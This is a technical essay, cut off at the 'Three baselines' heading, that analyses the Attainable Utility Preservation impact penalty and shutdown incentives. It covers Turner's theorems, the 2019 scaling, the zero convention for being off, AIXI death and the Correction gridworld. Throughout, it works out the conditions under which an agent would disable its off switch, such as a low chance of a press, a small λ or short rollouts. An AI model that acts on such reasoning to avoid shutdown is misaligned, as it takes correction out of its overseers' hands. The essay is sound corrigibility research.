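A small p makes for a small penalty, which looks like a weakness. If there is only one chance in a thousand that the person will press the switch, disabling it costs 0.001V before scaling. But the agent also has less to gain. If disabling the switch helps only in the worlds where the person would have pressed it, and the agent gains U in task utility in those worlds, its expected gain is pU. The action is worth taking only if

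$$pU > \frac{pV}{N\times\text{ImpactUnit}}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad U > \frac{V}{N\times\text{ImpactUnit}}.$$

In the corridor V is 1, so the agent would interfere with the switch only if U exceeded 2, and no task utility can exceed 1. The probability of a press cancels out, so the agent leaves the switch alone whether that probability is 99 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

This no longer holds if disabling the switch also helps in worlds where nobody would press it. Suppose the switch blocks a shortcut, and removing it adds 0.01 to the task utility whether or not anyone would have pressed it. At p = 0.001 the scaled penalty in the corridor is 0.002, so the agent removes the switch. At p = 0.95 the penalty is 1.9, so the agent takes the long way round. When a switch is in the agent's way, the penalty protects it least if the agent doesn't expect anyone to press it.

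Turner's own result, Theorem 3, sets a more cautious condition. It covers an agent whose task would go best if it avoided shutdown, with U as the additional utility it expects to be able to achieve if nobody disables it. He concludes that the agent becomes "off-switch corrigible", preferring ∅ to disabling the switch, whenever

$$U < \frac{\text{Penalty}(\text{avoid})}{N\times\text{ImpactUnit}}.$$

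In the notation above, the right-hand side is pV/(N × ImpactUnit), so the condition compares the gain if the person were certain to press with a penalty already reduced by p. At p = 0.1 in the corridor, Theorem 3 covers only agents that would gain less than 0.2, whereas including p on both sides gives a limit of 2. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent can fail it and still leave the switch alone.

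The same applies to the theorem's stronger clause, under which an agent with any task accepts the off switch if the scaled penalty exceeds 1. This requires p to be above one half in the corridor, but only above 0.1 per cent with a more realistic budget of N × ImpactUnit = 0.001 and V = 1.

Turner points out that Theorem 3 applies to anything that might disable the agent, not just a designated switch. He counts this as a success because it weakens self-protection in general. It also means that the penalty is the same whether a supervisor or a flat battery would disable the agent. If a robot's battery will run out unless it plugs itself in, recharging incurs the same penalty, pV, as cutting the wire to the switch.

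In every version of the condition, the designers' budget, N, matters as much as the zero rule. Turner proposed starting with a small N and raising it slowly until the agent became useful. In the corridor, with V = 1 and ImpactUnit = 0.5, disabling the switch when shutdown is otherwise certain has a scaled penalty of 2 at N = 1, 1 at N = 2 and 0.67 at N = 3. At N = 3, an agent that could complete its whole task by disabling the switch would do so. With a paperclip-sized unit, N can be much larger, but each increase still lowers the penalty for disabling the switch.

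Turner considered using the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal, and thought it might be possible to make Theorem 3 always hold for such an agent. The inequality above suggests why. If U and V cover the same period, U can't be larger than V, because the agent can't gain more on its task than it could attain. Any budget below 1 would then make avoiding shutdown a net loss for the agent.

### An agent that already accepts shutdown

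Lemma 4 covers the easier case, in which an agent that simply maximises its task utility already prefers ∅ both to avoiding shutdown and to shutting itself down. Turner concludes that the agent keeps these preferences when AUP's penalty is added, because ∅ has no penalty and the penalties for the other two options can't be negative. The lemma doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which has more to gain from cutting the wire than from waiting.

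The one-line proof also compares only the first action of each plan. Suppose the best plan that begins with waiting has a task utility of 0.9, but its later steps carry scaled penalties of 0.8, leaving 0.1. Another plan begins with disabling the switch and has a task utility of 0.85 and total penalties of 0.1, leaving 0.75. The penalties then lead an agent that would otherwise wait to disable the switch, unless some other plan that begins with waiting leaves more than 0.75. So the lemma must also assume that waiting does not commit the agent to heavier penalties later.

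### Certain shutdown and mistaken expectations

Turner tested the corridor example in two harder situations. In the first, which he calls "Temptation", the agent starts in the left-hand square and its task is to be in the right-hand one. It is certain that the person will switch it off unless it disables the switch, so it can complete the task only by disabling the switch. Turner reuses the scaled penalty of 1.9, which he calculated for a 95 per cent chance of shutdown. When shutdown is certain, the penalty is 1 and the scaled penalty is 2. The difference doesn't affect the outcome, because completing the task earns at most 1 before the penalty. With a scaled penalty of 2, the total is at most −1, while doing nothing earns 0.

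In the second, "Bad Priors", the agent has the wrong expectations. The person now needs one turn to take out the off switch and another to press it. The agent again wants the left-hand square, and it puts the chance that the person will do this at 0.1 per cent. Disabling the switch would have a scaled penalty of 0.002 and would gain the agent at most 0.001, so it stays where it is. Then it sees the person take out the switch. It now expects shutdown with near certainty and has one turn left to avoid it.

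The agent still does nothing, because it recalculates the baseline from its new beliefs. Doing nothing now leads to shutdown, so avoiding shutdown incurs the full penalty. (Turner again gives 1.9, though near certainty would make it slightly less than 2.) If the baseline were fixed at the first step, the agent would instead compare everything with the 0.999 it originally expected to be able to attain, and shutdown would count as a large impact. It would then minimize the penalty by disabling the switch, which would let it attain what it had mistakenly predicted.

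In both cases the agent can affect whether it is shut down. Lemma 3 deals with an agent that cannot. If it believes that it will certainly be off by the end of the epoch whatever it does now, it does nothing. In the proof, if the agent is off in every case by the time the long-term window opens, it attains 0 after acting and 0 after waiting. The long-term penalty is then |0 − 0| = 0, whether the agent knocks over a paint bucket or burns down the building. The proof does not rely on the high penalty for survival.

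The long-term version of ImpactUnit also falls to 0, since making a paperclip can't change what an agent attains once it is off. A separate rule stops the agent by giving every action except ∅ a penalty of 1.01 if either the immediate or the long-term ImpactUnit is 0 at the current step. Turner describes ImpactUnit as a canary for the long-term penalty, and suggests that the agent signal when the rule takes effect so that people can take it offline.

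The canary responds only to a value of exactly zero. Suppose the agent gives itself one chance in a thousand of still being on at the end of the epoch, whatever it does. The long-term ImpactUnit is tiny but not zero, so the rule doesn't apply. The long-term penalties of ordinary actions are a thousandth of what they would be if the agent were sure to stay on, but the agent still divides them by a unit that Turner calculates from immediate effects. Only the immediate penalty then restrains the agent much. Turner doesn't discuss this case.

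Lemma 3 also doesn't apply to escape. Turner cited it when a critic described an AI that would run briefly before being switched off, but had one action that might let it escape. The lemma requires that the agent be certain to be shut down whatever it does, which isn't true if an action could prevent the shutdown. Theorem 3 is the result that applies to escape, and it assumes that the designers have set a low enough budget.

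### A scale that depends on the expected future

The 2019 version also adds up differences in attainable utility, but it divides the sum by something else. Turner and colleagues define the scale as

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

The penalty is divided by the total the agent could attain on its auxiliary goals after taking ∅. If taking ∅ leads to shutdown, that total is very small, so the penalty for avoiding shutdown becomes extremely large.

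Suppose the only auxiliary goal is R_on, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and γ = 0.996. If the agent takes ∅ and then goes off for good, it collects only the 1 for the present step. If it prevents the shutdown and stays on forever, it can attain 250. The penalty for preventing the shutdown is therefore 249, and because the scale is 1, the scaled penalty is also 249. These figures come from applying the 2019 formulas to this case, not from the paper's experiments.

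If ∅ would keep the agent on forever and the agent instead shuts itself down, its attainable utility falls from 250 to 1. The penalty is again 249, but the scale is now 250, so the scaled penalty is 0.996. Avoiding shutdown is therefore penalized 250 times as heavily as causing it, even though attainable utility changes by the same amount. Under the 2018 version, with the same budget in both cases, the two scaled penalties would be equal.

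For a case in between, suppose the person can press the switch only at the end of the present step, and does so with probability p. The attainable utility after ∅ is then 250 − 249p. The right half of this table shows the two penalties divided by that amount, and the left half shows the 2018 corridor for comparison.

| Chance of shutdown after ∅ | 2018: avoid | 2018: shut down | 2019: avoid | 2019: shut down |
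|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 1.998 | 0.001 | 0.996 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.996 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 17.6 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 249 | 0 |

In the 2019 version, the penalty for causing a shutdown never exceeds 1 before the designers apply the weight λ, because an agent can't lose more than everything it had, while the penalty for gains has no such limit. The designers can also divide by the penalty of some mild action, as in 2018, which would make the penalties for gains and losses symmetrical again. This would fail if R_on were the only goal, because a mild action such as making a paperclip does not affect how long the agent stays on, so the scale would be zero.

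The 2019 version has no rule that excludes an action whose scaled penalty is above 1, so even a penalty of 249 does not necessarily prevent one. The agent subtracts λ times the scaled penalty from its reward, and the total reward can be large enough to outweigh it. The coffee robot earns 1 per cup, with γ = 0.996. If it faces certain shutdown and spends this step cutting the wire, its future cups are worth 249. At the default λ of 0.67, the penalty subtracts about 167, which leaves 82. If it brings one last cup and accepts the shutdown, it gets 1. It therefore cuts the wire, and would do so for any λ below about 0.996. A robot that could earn only a single reward of 1 by avoiding shutdown would accept it, because the penalty of about 167 would exceed the reward.

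The probability no longer cancels even for that second robot, because p now appears in the scale as well. If the reward would otherwise come after the moment when the switch might be pressed, and collecting it leaves the robot running, disabling the switch gains the robot about p and incurs a penalty of 0.67 × 249p/(250 − 249p). At p = 0.5 the penalty is 0.66, so the robot leaves the switch alone. At p = 0.1 the penalty is 0.074, less than the gain of 0.1, so it disables the switch. The robot disables the switch when the chance of a press is below about one in three and leaves it alone when the chance is higher.

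A λ slightly above 1 would deter this robot at every probability, but it would also keep the robot from finishing any task that ends the episode. One limitation of the original method listed in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* is that it offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. These calculations assume that the shutdown is one step away, so the agent has no later chance to disable the switch.

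## Why zero is not a neutral value for being off

All these penalties depend on V, the gap between what the agent can attain while on and the zero it attains while off. V depends on where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale, a choice that is arbitrary for most purposes but not for shutdown.

### Shifting the rewards

If a robot has γ = 0.9 and an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step it is on, then being on has a value of 10 and being off has a value of 0. AUP therefore gives a penalty of 10, before scaling, to an action that prevents an otherwise certain shutdown.

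Subtracting 1 from every reward the robot can get while it is on gives a running robot no reason to behave differently, because every way of spending its time loses the same amount. But being on is now worth 0, the same as being off, so avoiding shutdown incurs no penalty. Subtracting 2 instead makes being on worth −10, so an agent with this goal would prefer to be off. If we subtract the same amount from the off state's reward too, being on is still worth 10 more than being off.

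| Reward per step while on | Value of being on | Value of being off, fixed at 0 | Value of being off, shifted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (subtract 1) | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| −1 (subtract 2) | −10 | 0 | −20 |

In general, if the agent gets r per step while on and d per step while off, the difference is (r − d)/(1 − γ). Only r − d matters. Setting d to zero therefore means nothing until the designer has also fixed the live rewards. (Utility indifference, a rival approach, amounts to choosing the value of being off so that the agent doesn't care either way.)

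Because AUP uses absolute differences, the last row restores the penalty of 10 even with the off state fixed at 0, but only if the robot has no way to switch itself off. Attainable utility assumes the best possible behaviour, and a robot with this goal would press an off button at once if it had one. It would then receive a single reward of −1 for being on, so the penalty for avoiding shutdown would be 1.

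### Proposition 1 and episodes that end

*Conservative Agency* contains a result that seems to rule this out. Part (a) of its Proposition 1 replaces every auxiliary reward function R with R′ = cR + b, where c is positive and b is any number. Turner and colleagues conclude that the penalty is simply multiplied by c. If the designer also uses the penalty of some mild action as the scale, c cancels and nothing changes at all. The proof relies on the equation

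$$Q_{R'} = c\,Q_R + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last term is the value of receiving b at every step forever. It is the same after the proposed action as after ∅, so it cancels out of the difference.

This requires the agent to keep receiving b at every step, even after shutdown. The assumption holds in a decision process that never ends, including one in which s_off is a state whose reward shifts with the rest. It fails if shutdown ends the episode. The attainable utility after shutdown then stays at 0 when the rewards shift, whereas by the equation it should become b/(1 − γ), which is −10 for b = −1 and γ = 0.9. So the proposition is correct for the endless process it describes, but it doesn't carry over to gridworlds with episodes that end.

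The choice of zero affects only the penalties for causing or avoiding shutdown, because those actions change how long the agent stays on. If a robot would run for equally long whether or not it breaks a vase, b still cancels and the penalty for breaking the vase doesn't change.

Part (b) similarly claims that if the designer multiplies the task reward by c and adds b, the agent will behave as before as long as λ is also multiplied by c. This claim needs the same assumption. In the gridworlds, where reaching the goal ends the episode, adding 0.1 to the reward for every step would make standing still for all 20 steps worth about 2, while walking to the goal in five steps would be worth at most 1.5.

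Turner and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by drawing auxiliary rewards from the range 0 to 1, so no live state can be worth less than being off for any auxiliary goal. They also require positive auxiliary rewards whenever the designer uses total attainable utility as the scale, which keeps the denominator positive and zero at the bottom of the range.

The range from which rewards are drawn strongly affects how much shutdown matters. Suppose an agent can settle in any of nine cells, and each cell's reward is a random draw between 0 and 1. The best of nine draws averages 0.9, so with γ = 0.9 being on is worth about 9 (ignoring the time it takes to get there), and being off is worth 0. If the draws are between −1 and 0 instead, the best cell averages −0.1, so being on is worth about −1. Shifting the range this way doesn't change how the goals rank the nine cells, but it shrinks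 the average gap between being on and being off from 9 to 1.

The 2018 version rules out negative scores, but a score of 0 for being off is still not neutral. For any utility function u, let u′ score (1 + u)/2 on every record except the blank tape, which still scores 0. Both functions are admissible, and they rank non-blank records in the same order. If the agent can attain 0.2 on u, it can attain 0.6 on u′, so certain shutdown lowers the attainable score by three times as much on u′, while differences between non-blank records are half as large. Turner's weights for the different goals therefore determine how heavily shutdown counts relative to other effects.

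### Death in universal agents

Theorists encountered the same problem before AUP, in work on AIXI. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers study it only in theory.

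Some of the programs AIXI uses to predict its observations stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no further observations and takes no further actions. If an agent gives its two possible next observations probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, it has a 0.2 chance of dying at that step.

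Theorem 5 shows that the agent behaves as if death had a reward of zero, even though this definition doesn't assign death a reward. The proof adds a death state that the agent can't leave, assigns the missing probability to it and sets its reward to 0. The added terms are all zero, so every policy has the same value as before.

Theorems 7 and 8 apply to an agent that knows its true environment and has some available action with a non-zero value. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If they are bounded and always negative, it will take such an action whenever it has one. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome with the standard reward range of 0 to 1, and the best with a range of −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues find this surprising, because adding a constant to all rewards normally leaves an agent's behaviour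 unchanged. Here it changes behaviour because the implicit reward for death stays at 0 while the others shift.

They suggest that a designer could exploit this with a "tripwire". An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They add that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk in its own right. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats the death state as a shutdown state and counts this agent as not resisting shutdown. The agent would still not be corrigible by the criteria of Soares and colleagues, because it has an incentive to cause its own shutdown.

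When AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, each risk it survives makes it more confident that there was no risk, because it never observes the cases in which it died. If it initially gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10 per cent chance of death at each step, then after surviving ten steps its odds on the dangerous one are 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 to 1, and after fifty steps about 0.005 to 1. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to zero on the course of action it follows, even if the true chance does not. This doesn't extend to actions it hasn't taken, so if it has never jumped off a cliff, it can still believe that jumping would kill it.

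In AUP, the penalty for avoiding shutdown is pV, where p is the agent's estimate of the chance of shutdown. An agent that learned p only from its own survival would underestimate it, and would be penalised too little for removing an off switch in its way. People can correct this by giving the agent other evidence, such as records of robots they have switched off.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that treating the shortfall as ignorance is just as natural as treating it as death. A program that stops producing predictions may leave what happens next unspecified. One way to value such a gap is to assume the worst continuation that the reward range allows, which they do with the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever,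 so the death and ignorance interpretations give the same value.

The death and ignorance interpretations differ when 0 is not a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the agent collects that reward. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^{−t}. If the end of the interaction means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes a reward of at least 1 at every missing step, and always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 by their definitions. The table also shows what happens if a designer subtracts 1 from both rewards.

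| Rewards | The end means | Always 1 | Always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Death | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Ignorance | 0 | 1/3 |

Under the death interpretation, the shift makes a cautious agent reckless. Under the ignorance interpretation, the risky policy is better by 1/3 in both cases, because the assumed reward for the missing steps shifts with the others. An AUP designer could get the same effect by giving the off state the lowest reward in the range. For rewards between 0 and 1, that reward is zero, so one possible reason for the zero rule is that it treats being off as the worst outcome. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that such pessimism is justified, and they know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death.

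### Termination bias in reinforcement learning

The same convention affects agents that people train in practice. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues found it in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns a task from an expert's demonstrations (*Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, 2018). A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent's reward is based on D. When the episode ends, the rewards stop, which amounts to a reward of zero from then on.

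One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode even if it imitates the expert badly. Another, log D, is always negative, so the agent gains by ending the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first case with an expert who goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With a fully trained discriminator, the first move earns about 0.3, the second earns about 0.477, and a move back from state 2 to state 1 earns almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of about 0.77. An agent that goes to state 2, returns to state 1 and then heads for the goal gets a higher return, about 1.06.

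They then tested how much of an agent's apparent success could come from this bias. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop without falling over. They replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always gave 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the demonstrations directly. Staying upright, which is much of the task in Hopper, prolonged the episode and so earned the agent more reward.

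In tasks that reward speed, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. The agent had 600 human demonstrations, but the bias from an always-positive reward with no special treatment of endings kept it from learning anything from them. It quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations once the discriminator learned a reward for the state after the end, r(s_a), in place of the implicit zero. In principle this adds γr(s_a)/(1 − γ) to the value of the final step, but computing it with that formula was much less stable in practice than learning it step by step.

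This remedy suits imitation because the demonstrations give evidence of whether the expert prefers to finish, as an expert who hurries to the goal evidently does. There is no such evidence for AUP's random auxiliary goals, so the designer has to choose the reward for being off.

Not every ending should count as an ending of this kind. Researchers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, only so that the agent can start again somewhere else. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that if the task itself has no time limit, the agent should not treat such a timeout as the end of all reward. When it learns from a step with reward r that leads to state s′, its target y should be

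$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment ended the episode},\\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout},\end{cases}$$

where v̂(s′) is the agent's current estimate of the value of s′.

Pardo and colleagues tested the rule in a gridworld with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move gave a reward of −1, and training episodes lasted three steps. An agent that treated the timeout as a real ending always headed for the nearer goal, while one that followed the rule learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere, which is the best policy without a time limit. In Hopper, an agent that followed the rule trained on episodes of a few hundred steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps.

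If the time limit is a real part of the task, the agent should be told how much time remains. Given this information, the hopping robot threw itself forward near the end of its time to gain distance, in what Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The fall did not matter because it came after the last reward that counted. The zero rule similarly makes an AUP agent ignore anything that happens after a shutdown that is certain to happen, which is why Turner's 2018 version needs its immediate penalty and its canary.

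The AUP gridworlds mix the two kinds of ending. Pressing the off switch ends the agent's prospects, but the 20-step limit may be only a convenience, and the agent doesn't observe the time. Turner and colleagues' published update rule has no separate case for either. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends treating time limits as a setting that the learning system can adjust, not as part of the task. On that view, only the off switch and perhaps the goal cell should bring attainable utility to zero.

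### Being off as a loss of options

Instead of fixing a special value for being off, a designer can treat it as one more state with its own reward, as Turner and colleagues do in their power-seeking theorems. (They write this state as ∅, the AUP symbol for the null action.)

They measure an agent's power in a state s by how well it could do, on average, over a range of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\bigr].$$

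Here V*_R(s) is the highest value the agent can attain from s under reward function R. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent cannot control, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. For random rewards between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 for an agent that is off and 2/3 for one that can settle in either of two states. An agent that can stay where it is or visit a second state, but must come straight back, has a power of about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because it can collect the second state's reward only every other step.

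At γ = 0.9, the average total value is 5 for being off and 6.5 for having a choice of two states. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these values to −5 and −3.5. The difference is still 1.5 because the off state's reward shifts with the others.

For any reward function, Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states and ask which action is optimal in most of them, so their theorems do not depend on random draws. Suppose an agent must end up in one of three places, A, B or off, and the rewards are 5, 3 and 1. Being off gets the 5 in two of the six possible assignments, so staying on is best in the other four. Subtracting 10 from all three rewards doesn't change this count. If the reward for being off were fixed at zero, staying on would be best in every case before the subtraction and in none after it.

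The majority of cases in which the agent stays on grows with the number of places it can settle. With 999 live places and the off state, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward would choose to be off in one case out of a thousand, if no two rewards are equal. Corollary 6.14 shows more generally that, for most reward functions, such agents tend not to end up in any one given resting state. They may pass through such a state on the way to another, but a terminal state has no way out, so they tend to avoid it entirely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the argument with an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down, and notes that only a very particular reward function would favour shutdown.

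Researchers dispute how much this shows about real systems. The theorem counts every reassignment equally, but designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling them, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if self-preservation is a widely useful goal, it takes substantial further premises to conclude that shutting systems down will be catastrophically difficult. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the formal claim to many decision procedures that are not optimal, while *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) limits it by proving that no notion of power can rank all the options an agent might face.

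An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. The appendix to the power-seeking paper gives an example, repeated in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3. The second is still optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, because for those the first would be a detour.

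AUP could adopt the same treatment by giving the off state a random reward under each auxiliary goal. Proposition 1 would then also hold for shutdown, but the penalties would change. In the earlier example with nine cells and γ = 0.9, the average gap between being on and being off was 9 under the zero rule, and 1 after a shift of −1. With a random reward for being off, the average absolute gap is about 4.2, both before and after the shift. The gap is smaller than 9 partly because being off is now worth 5 on average, and under one goal in ten it is worth more than being on.

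The change is much greater in the 2019 version, which divides by what the agent could attain after ∅. Suppose ∅ leads to certain shutdown after the present step, γ is 0.996, and the agent's present state has an average reward of 1/2. The scaled penalty for avoiding shutdown is about 448 under the zero rule, but about 0.83 with a random reward for being off. In the second case, at the default λ of 0.67, the agent would lose 0.56, so a single task reward of 1 would be enough to make it avoid shutdown. Almost all of the larger penalty comes from the convention that an agent can attain nothing once it is off.

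A designer could raise λ to compensate. Under the zero rule, an agent with λ above 1 will never finish a task that ends the episode. If the end of the episode is a state with its own random reward, the scaled penalty for finishing falls from 1 to about 0.46. In this example, any λ between about 1.2 and 2.2 would let the agent finish a task worth 1 but deter it from avoiding shutdown for the same reward. A λ in this range would not deter the coffee robot, which earns a reward of 1 at every step it stays on.

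Treating shutdown as a loss of options also gives a robot that is off the same power, 1/2, as a robot that is on but bolted to the floor, with no choice about what state it will be in. The zero rule distinguishes the two. AUP would still penalise an agent for moving from one state to the other, because it compares them goal by goal and the two states have different rewards. But the penalty would reflect only which rewards happened to be drawn, since on average the agent would neither gain nor lose.

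## The off-switch gridworld: which versions of the penalty leave the switch alone

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in Correction, a small gridworld with an off switch. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, but the level shuts it down after two steps unless it first disables the switch by touching it. Two steps are too few to reach the goal, so the agent can earn the reward only by disabling the switch. The researchers wanted it to leave the switch alone, shut down and earn nothing.

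Turner had built an earlier form of the level in 2018, called Survival Incentive. It was the last of seven gridworlds and, he thought, the only one that really showed AUP's strengths. He expected relative reachability, the measure from Krakovna and colleagues, to pass the other six and fail this one. In *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, the post that introduced the 2019 paper, he chose the level, by then called Survival, as one of two results to animate.

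### Seven agents

According to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, the guide to the experiment code, the agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. The researchers score its performance, but the agent never observes that score, so nothing in its reward indicates that the switch matters. The auxiliary goals don't either, because they are 30 random reward functions. The settings are again γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67.

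One agent, Model-free AUP, learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, and the researchers ran 50 trials. Standard maximises reward with no penalty. The other five planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level. Most of these five are ablations, meaning that they differ from full AUP in one design choice. The table shows results for Correction and for two levels, Offset and Interference, that test whether a penalty creates perverse incentives.

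| Agent | How it differs from full AUP | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Has no model, so compares only one step of waiting | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Decrease AUP | Counts losses but not gains | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state AUP | Compares with the start of the episode | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted | Pass | Fail | Pass |
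| Relative reachability | Counts lost access to states, compared with never having acted | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard | Has no penalty | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Every agent except Standard also passed two levels about ordinary side effects, one with a crate that can get stuck in a corner and one with a person in the way. Only two of the seven agents passed Correction.

### One step of waiting

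Model-free AUP compares disabling the switch now with waiting for one step and then acting as well as possible. Take the earlier example, with R_on as the only auxiliary goal. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, it stays on forever:

$$Q(s_1,\text{disable}) = 1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 250.$$

If it waits, it still collects 1 for the first step, and it can disable the switch at the second:

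$$Q(s_1,\varnothing) = 1+\gamma\,Q(s_2,\text{disable}) = 1+0.996\times 250 = 250.$$

The two values are equal, so the penalty is 0. Turner and colleagues give it as 1, as does Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. R_on gives the agent its reward for the first step whichever action it takes. If the agent lost one step's reward by waiting, the penalty would be 1, because 250 − 0.996 × 250 = 1.

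The second step is the agent's last chance to disable the switch. Waiting is now worth 1 and disabling is worth 250, so the penalty for disabling is 249. The one-step comparison therefore penalizes disabling the switch heavily at the second step but not at all at the first, so an agent that looks ahead will disable it at the first step.

Random auxiliary goals give nearly the same result. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, postponing a plan by one step changes its value by at most 1, while a surviving agent can typically attain more than 200. After scaling and multiplying by λ, the penalty for disabling the switch early is about 0.003 at most, too small to deter the agent when the goal is worth 1. In another post, also titled *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner calls the two futures the agent compares "the same, basically".

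He had already run into this problem in 2018. The agent that planned with access to the simulator could predict the effects of a long wait, but the agent that learned a table of Q-values could compare the effects of waiting just one step. The 2019 results for Model-free AUP and full AUP differ for the same reason.

### Waiting past the deadline

Full AUP passes because it uses rollouts. The agent compares its attainable utility after disabling the switch and waiting four steps with what it would be after waiting five steps. By then the level has shut down the agent that only waited. Under R_on, attainable utility is 250 if the agent disables the switch and 0 if it only waits, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 250 at the first step too.

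Turner and colleagues report that the results were not sensitive to the length of the rollout, as long as the relevant events happened within it. In Correction a short rollout is enough, because shutdown comes after two steps. If shutdown came after 100 steps and the rollout still lasted five, an agent that had waited through the rollout could disable the switch afterwards. Both futures would then have a value of 250, so disabling the switch would again incur no penalty.

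Krakovna and colleagues note this weakness. Turner's rollouts compare the two futures at a single moment, so they miss anything that happens later. Their alternative takes a weighted average of attainable utility over an endless run of null actions:

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V(s_{t+k}),$$

where V(s_{t+k}) is what the agent could attain after k further null actions. In Correction, an agent that has disabled the switch can attain 250 at every point, so the average is 250. An agent that has waited once can still attain 250, but after one more null action it is off and all later terms are zero. Its average is 0.004 × 250 = 1, and the penalty is 249.

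With a deadline of 100 steps, the same formula gives a penalty of about 168, so it detects a shutdown that a five-step rollout misses. But the weights also shrink with time, and with a deadline of 1,000 steps the penalty is only about 5. An agent with enough to gain could then disable the switch early and incur only a small penalty. Naiff and Goel treat the length of the window as a general problem for any measure that compares an action with future inaction. An off switch makes this problem worse because the agent may not know when someone will press it.

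### Gains and losses

Decrease AUP uses rollouts but still disables the switch, because it penalizes only losses and avoiding shutdown is a gain. For R_on, AUP counts |250 − 0| = 250, whereas Decrease AUP counts max(0 − 250, 0) = 0. Under the zero rule, Decrease AUP also counts 0 for every other auxiliary goal with non-negative rewards, so drawing more of them would not help.

Relative reachability fails for this reason too. It looks at each state s and asks how much harder the agent's action has made it to reach:

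$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\bigl(R(s';s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr).$$

Here R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, s_t is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. The agent in the baseline is off and can't go anywhere, while the agent that disabled the switch can walk around the whole level. No state is harder to reach than it is from the baseline, so the penalty is zero.

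That holds only if shutdown ends the episode, as it does in Turner's gridworlds. If the level had a state for being off, disabling the switch would make that state unreachable (assuming the agent had no other way to shut down). The baseline agent would already be in the off state, so the formula would count the full loss of that state. Correction has about 19 states, so the penalty would be about 0.05, too little to outweigh a reward of 1 unless the designers gave the penalty a large weight.

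The abstract of the first version of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) claims that AUP matches or outperforms relative reachability. The table supports the claim, but the advantage doesn't come from measuring utility instead of reachability. Krakovna and colleagues treat whether to count gains and what to measure as separate choices, so a designer could penalise gains in reachability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues did not test this, but they expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it counted gains and used AUP's baseline.

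### Three baselines

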